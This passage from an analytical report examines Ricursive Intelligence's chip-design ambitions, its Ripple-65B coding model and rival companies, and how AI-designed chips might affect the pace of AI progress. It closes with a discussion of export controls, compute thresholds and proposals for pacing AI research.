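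INSTA can also calculate how much each connection adds to the total lateness, so a program can improve a layout directly instead of learning by trial and error. A placement program built this way cut total lateness by up to 59 per cent compared with a leading academic program. It uses no reinforcement learning, so faster timing analysis could help AlphaChip's competitors as much as its successors. Yi-Chen Lu, the paper's first author, appears to have since joined Ricursive, but no public evidence links INSTA to the company's software.

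### Ripple-65B Preview

In early November 2026, Ricursive released its first model, a language model that anyone can download, modify and use commercially. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes it as a general-purpose version of a private model that runs the company's chip design platform. A chip design company has reason to be interested in a coding model because writing a chip's logic code takes about 25 per cent of engineering time and checking it takes about 60 per cent, according to a report by ChipAgents, a maker of AI design tools, cited by Huxiu.

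Ripple has 65 billion parameters, and Ricursive pre-trained it on 12 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It can take in up to a million tokens at once. Its main result is on TerminalBench 2.1, a test in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The company compared it with other American open-weight models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | TerminalBench 2.1 score |
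|---|---|---|
| Ripple-65B Preview | 65 | 80.5 |
| Reflection Beam | 501 | 80.1 |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | 816 | 76.4 |
| Thinking Machines Inkling | 975 | 63.8 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 56.4 |

Ripple's 0.4-point lead over Beam is too small to mean much, but Ripple matches Beam with about an eighth of the parameters. The comparison leaves out Chinese models and all closed ones.

Ripple trails Inkling 2 Small on other benchmarks, according to Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Decoder. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives that model's size as 594 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion of them per token. Ripple uses all 65 billion of its parameters for every token, so it takes much less memory to store than Inkling 2 Small but needs nearly four times as much computation for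 each one.

Mirhoseini helped introduce the mixture-of-experts design, but Ricursive made Ripple a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in every step. Dense models are simpler to train across many processors. Ricursive reports that it used 40 per cent of its processors' theoretical capacity throughout training without writing any special low-level code.

Ricursive puts the total cost of developing Ripple at $32 million, including the experiments before the final training run. That is about a tenth of the money the company has raised. Ricursive also estimates that Ripple cost a tenth as much as Reflection's model Beam, but this comparison is rough. The press reported that Reflection had committed to pay $150 million a month for computing, and Reflection said Beam took about two months to train, which gives $300 million. Reflection may have used some of that computing for other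 work.

Ricursive also reports a 16-fold gain in efficiency, which it measured on much smaller models. Its researchers started from the training recipe of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and tested changes on a series of small models of increasing size. At 4 billion parameters, a model trained with their final recipe predicted code as well as one trained with the Olmo 3 recipe would have with up to 16 times as much computing. The last change added much more code to the training data, so part of the gain probably came from specialising in code.

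The company expects the advantage to grow with size, because the gap between the two recipes' results widened as the models got larger. In its own experiments, however, one architecture change helped the smallest models but brought no improvement at 4 billion parameters, and the researchers dropped it, so the 16-fold figure may not hold at 65 billion.

Ripple shows that the founders' experience with synthetic data carries over to their new company. Ricursive bought no data for the later stages of training and generated its own tasks, adding harder ones as the model improved. Ripple reached its TerminalBench score after 1.4 million practice attempts, which Ricursive estimates is about a seventieth of the number Beam needed.

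Ripple's gains came from its architecture, data and training, not from a better chip. Ricursive designed it to run well on existing Nvidia hardware. The announcement is good evidence that a small team can train a strong coding model cheaply. It gives no results on chip design, so it provides very little evidence about the platform that the private version runs.

### Products and rivals

In the January 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, the founders said they would release a first product within a year and offer it to chip designers in general, not only to partners. As of early December 2026, Ricursive does not appear to have announced a design product for sale, a named customer or a taped-out chip. The year is not quite over, and chip companies often keep their suppliers secret, but several rivals have publicly announced more.

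The established EDA companies already have design tools and customers. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens receive more than 90 per cent of the world's spending on EDA software, according to Huxiu, and changing suppliers is slow and risky because a mistake can set a chip company back by months. They have also sold AI tools for years. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai, which uses reinforcement learning to choose settings for its design software, in 2020, and Cadence followed with a similar product, Cerebrus, in 2021. In September 2026 Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model that will learn to operate Synopsys's tools and revise designs according to the results. The plan is close to Ricursive's first phase, though Synopsys and OpenAI have yet to publish results from the model.

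ChipAgents has the strongest commercial record among the start-ups. Its software writes and checks chip code inside a customer's existing tools, and the company says more than 120 semiconductor companies have installed it. One of them, MediaTek, has also invested in ChipAgents. MediaTek had earlier extended AlphaChip for its own use, and Mirhoseini named MediaTek as a potential customer for Ricursive.

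Architect Labs, another start-up in Palo Alto, has gone furthest in using AI for the entire logic design. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an AI chip for robots and drones. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its AI system wrote and checked all the code in under two weeks. Redwood runs language models, but only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate another design. Architect Labs claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots, but that figure compares the Jetson's measured performance with a projection for a manufactured Redwood chip. Running a design on an FPGA avoids most of the physical design that a manufactured chip needs, including floorplanning.

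Cognichip has attracted investors with a plan similar to Ricursive's but does not appear to have announced a finished chip. Jeff Dean, who worked with Goldie and Mirhoseini on AlphaChip, has founded Discovery Loop, which intends to include chip design in its work but has no public results in the field yet.

OpenAI and Broadcom, which designs custom chips for other companies, have come closest so far to Ricursive's loop. In June 2026 they presented Jalapeño, a chip for running OpenAI's language models. Huxiu reports that it went from first design to tape-out in about nine months, compared with the usual 18 to 24, and that OpenAI's models helped explore designs and improve the arithmetic circuits. After the chips arrived from the factory, OpenAI's coding model wrote some of the software for them, and parts of that software ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts. The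 engineers still used standard EDA tools for the final checks. The companies have not said how much of the time saved was due to AI, and Broadcom's long experience with custom chips could account for much of it.

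## Whether AI-designed chips can speed up AI progress, and what that means for governance

Some researchers expect recursive self-improvement to lead to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at an ever-faster pace and far surpasses human ability. Sequoia Capital's *Ricursive Intelligence*, an investor's profile of the company, describes its chips and models as "recursively accelerating our path to artificial superintelligence". Whether AI-designed chips could cause an intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of new chips improves AI and how long each round takes.

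### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more factories. Ricursive covers only the design part of the chip technology loop.

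The loops differ in their delays. Better software can run on existing processors almost immediately. A better chip must first be manufactured and installed, which takes at least months, and increasing production usually requires new factories, which take years to build. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how well software uses it, could grow by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. This estimate is an upper bound and does not predict how much chip design will achieve.

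A loop accelerates only if research yields large enough gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expresses this condition for software as a ratio, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The same condition applies to chips. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles performance.

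Suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its performance. With r = 2, doubling the cumulative research makes the AI four times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes half as long, and progress accelerates. With r = 0.5, the AI becomes only 1.4 times as productive, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long, and progress slows.

Chips as a whole have been far above this threshold. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that research effort on chips had grown 18-fold since 1971, or about four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. But those gains came mainly from smaller transistors, which factories and their suppliers developed. Ricursive has to design with the transistors that factories already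 offer, so the returns to its research could be much lower.

### How much time faster design would save

Sequoia Capital puts chip design time at 12 to 24 months for mature manufacturing technologies and 18 to 36 months for leading-edge ones. If a hypothetical chip needed 24 months of design and 12 months of manufacture and installation, cutting design to one month would shorten the cycle from 36 months to 13. Faster design could save at most one more month, because manufacture and installation would still take 12.

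Twelve months may be optimistic. Google made its Trillium chip generally available to cloud customers in December 2024, 26 months after tape-out, though it may have used the chip internally before then. With a gap that long, the full cycle would take about two years even if design were instant.

Chipmakers also work on more than one generation of chips at a time. A company whose projects take 36 months can release a chip every year by starting a new project every year, and Nvidia has aimed for roughly that pace with its AI chips. Faster design would let engineers settle the specification later, so that a new chip suited the models of one year ago instead of three, but it would not necessarily make releases more frequent.

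Over ten years, a 36-month cycle allows about three rounds of improvement and a 13-month cycle about nine. If better design improved performance by 50 per cent in each round, a generous assumption, nine rounds would multiply it by 38. Software has been improving much faster. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, software would deliver a 36-fold gain in two years. Software may not keep up that pace for a decade, and chip gains would multiply software gains, but chip design still looks like a much slower loop than software.

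### The case for the loop

The founders call chip design the critical bottleneck for AI progress. Their best argument is that faster design would let engineers develop chips and models together.

Cheaper design would also make custom chips worthwhile for more companies. Sequoia Capital puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600 million to $650 million. If a custom chip halved the cost of running a model, a $600 million design would pay for itself only if the company expected to spend at least $1.2 billion running the model on ordinary chips. If AI cut the design cost to $60 million, that threshold would fall to $120 million. Many more companies spend that much, although each would still have to pay for manufacturing.

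More computing power would in turn speed up software research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. By this model, if Ricursive's chips doubled the research computing that a laboratory could afford, with labour unchanged, software progress would be 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast. This substantial gain would come on top of any direct benefit from training larger models.

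Some software improvements also become more valuable as training runs grow. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by four in a much larger one. Ricursive Intelligence found a mild case of this while developing Ripple, when a change to how the network normalises its internal signals made no difference in small models but helped in those with 4 billion parameters or more. Better chips would allow larger runs, and so more of these gains.

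AI has already improved the hardware and low-level software that AI runs on. In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One of its programs, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit as well, and Google adopted the change for a forthcoming TPU.

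The loop is real in AlphaEvolve's case, because Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models. But the gains are small, and most came from software that Google could use immediately on its existing chips. The circuit improvement had to wait for the next chip. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it was extending its work on Jalapeño's circuits to AMD's hardware, so the hardware side of the loop no longer depends on Google alone.

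### Factories, memory, power and faster software

Designing chips faster does not add manufacturing capacity. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Advanced AI chips also need specialised packaging and fast memory, which only a few companies supply. If factory capacity, packaging or memory is scarce, designing chips in a month would mostly leave more designs waiting to be manufactured.

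The shortage of factories makes better chip designs more valuable, although it weakens the case for designing chips quickly. When a company can get only a fixed number of silicon wafers, or a fixed amount of electricity, it has to get more computing from each wafer or watt. So far, the public evidence for AI-made layouts is that AlphaChip's used a few per cent less wire, and there is no published figure for the gain in speed.

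Memory limits how much a better processor can help. At two bytes per parameter, Ripple's 65 billion parameters take up 130 gigabytes, and a processor has to read all of them to produce each token for a single user. Nvidia's H200 chip can read 4.8 terabytes per second, so each pass takes about 27 milliseconds. With ordinary token-by-token generation, the user gets at most 37 tokens per second, even if the chip does calculations faster. When the chip serves many users at once, each pass can produce a token for every user. A custom chip could also keep more of the model on the processor itself, but that memory would take up silicon that could otherwise be used for calculations.

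The most serious objection is that software may improve faster than the chip loop. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that better training methods can produce more capable models with the same amount of computing or less, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

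Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a laboratory may need thousands of experiments to find the methods that make its final training run cheap. Better chips could therefore help by supplying compute for the software loop, but they would not be the main source of acceleration.

The size of that role is uncertain. Tadepalli reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the growth in research computing is counted. Outsiders will struggle to settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

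The chip loop's effect on AI progress also depends on timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen as early as 2027. In the illustrative 36-month cycle, a chip begun in December 2026 would enter service in December 2029. If Patel is right, most of the acceleration will take place on chips that people have already designed. If software progress slows instead, the chip loop would have time to contribute.

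### The founders' answer on runaway improvement

TechCrunch raised the fear of AI designing its own brains at ever-increasing speed when it interviewed Goldie and Mirhoseini in February 2026. They replied that a more immediate and more likely result was greater efficiency, because better chips could let AI grow without consuming so much of the world's resources.

This is a reasonable account of what Ricursive might do in the next few years, but it doesn't address the worry. A chip that does more work per dollar and per watt would speed up the loop, and companies tend to use more computing when it gets cheaper. When Ricursive announced Ripple, it described the model as a step towards "closing the loop between models and the hardware that fuels them".

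Manufacturing delays are a better reason for calm. A design program can't turn its improvements into hardware without a factory, a buyer and many months of work by people who could stop it. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and the chip loop is easier to oversee than a software loop that runs inside one company's data centre. This safeguard is weaker if a chip design model is also good at AI research, since it could then contribute to the faster software loop. Ripple is a general-purpose coding model, so the two skills may not stay separate.

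### Export controls and the factories

The United States restricts exports of AI chips partly based on their performance. Under its October 2023 rules, a chip's score is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, and lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their area.

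Chip designers have repeatedly worked around such limits. About a month after the first version of the rules in October 2022, Nvidia introduced the A800, which had slower connections between chips. After the 2023 revision, it produced the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under one of the lower thresholds, 2,400. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running language models despite its low score. The US government began requiring licences for H20 sales in April 2025 and has changed its policy on such sales several times since.

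Designless chips could make this easier, because a customer could ask for a chip that stayed under the legal limit but was optimized for one model. A general performance score is a poor measure of a chip built for a single task. Regulators who take a year to revise a rule would also find it harder to keep up with companies that can redesign a chip in a month.

The effect on China would probably be smaller than this suggests. Huawei and other Chinese companies already have skilled chip designers, and their main difficulty is manufacturing. ASML cannot sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, so Chinese factories have to use older equipment, at higher cost and with more defects. Automated design might help Chinese companies get more from that equipment, but it would not replace the machines they can't buy. Countries and companies without chip designers would gain more, though they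 would still need a manufacturer willing to make their chips.

Manufacturing therefore remains the stronger point of control, provided manufacturers know who their real customers are. In 2024 the research company TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any connection with Huawei.

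In January 2025 the US government told factories to presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise, such as the designer being approved or a trusted packaging company confirming that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. These checks work best when factories deal with a few designers they know. If designless chips brought in hundreds of new customers with unfamiliar designs, factories would have much more to check. Ricursive could help by screening its own customers, since it would know what each chip was for before the factory did.

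### Compute thresholds

Other rules apply to models instead of chips and use the number of training operations as a rough sign of capability. Developers can estimate that number for a dense model as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Ripple's pre-training, this gives 6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion, or about 4.7 × 10^24 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ripple's pre-training took a little under half that many. California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, starts at 10^26 operations, about 21 times Ripple's pre-training total. Ripple's later training probably doesn't change these comparisons much, because its 1.4 million practice attempts would add less than 2 per cent if each ran to 100,000 tokens.

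Ripple therefore appears to fall outside the strictest duties in both places, despite its strong coding score. But a low count does not guarantee exemption, because the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

A better chip makes a training run cheaper and easier to hide, even though the run still needs the same number of operations. About 1,500 H100 processors could pre-train Ripple in three months at the 40 per cent utilisation that Ricursive reports. If chips were ten times as fast, about 150 would be enough, and a monitoring system that counts chips or measures electricity use could miss a cluster that small.

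Efficient software causes the same problem sooner. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) points out that some proposals for international agreements would let algorithms spread freely because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Based on Kaplan's figures, the necessary clusters may be smaller than those proposals assumed. A commenter notes that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones could still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

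### Whether plans to pace AI research would cover chip design

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would slow AI research or make it more visible, mainly at the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures would capture chip design if a laboratory did it in-house and counted it as AI research, but they would miss the same work at a separate supplier such as Ricursive unless the supplier also reported it.

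In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, subject to independent audits, and shift it away from research on more capable models. In their example, such research falls from 64 per cent of a company's computing to 19 per cent. They estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

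Chip design could weaken this cap even though it uses little computing itself. If a company replaced its processors with ones twice as powerful, 15 per cent of the new total would equal 30 per cent of the old one, so the company could double the computing it uses for research without breaking the rule. A limit on the absolute number of operations would prevent this. Regulators would also need to decide whether designing an AI chip counts as research on more capable models, since a company could otherwise classify it as ordinary engineering.

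Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first long training run. Laboratories would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would apply regardless of which chips trained a model, so faster hardware would only bring a company to them sooner. However, Kaplan notes that pre-training loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, and more powerful chips would allow more of that too.
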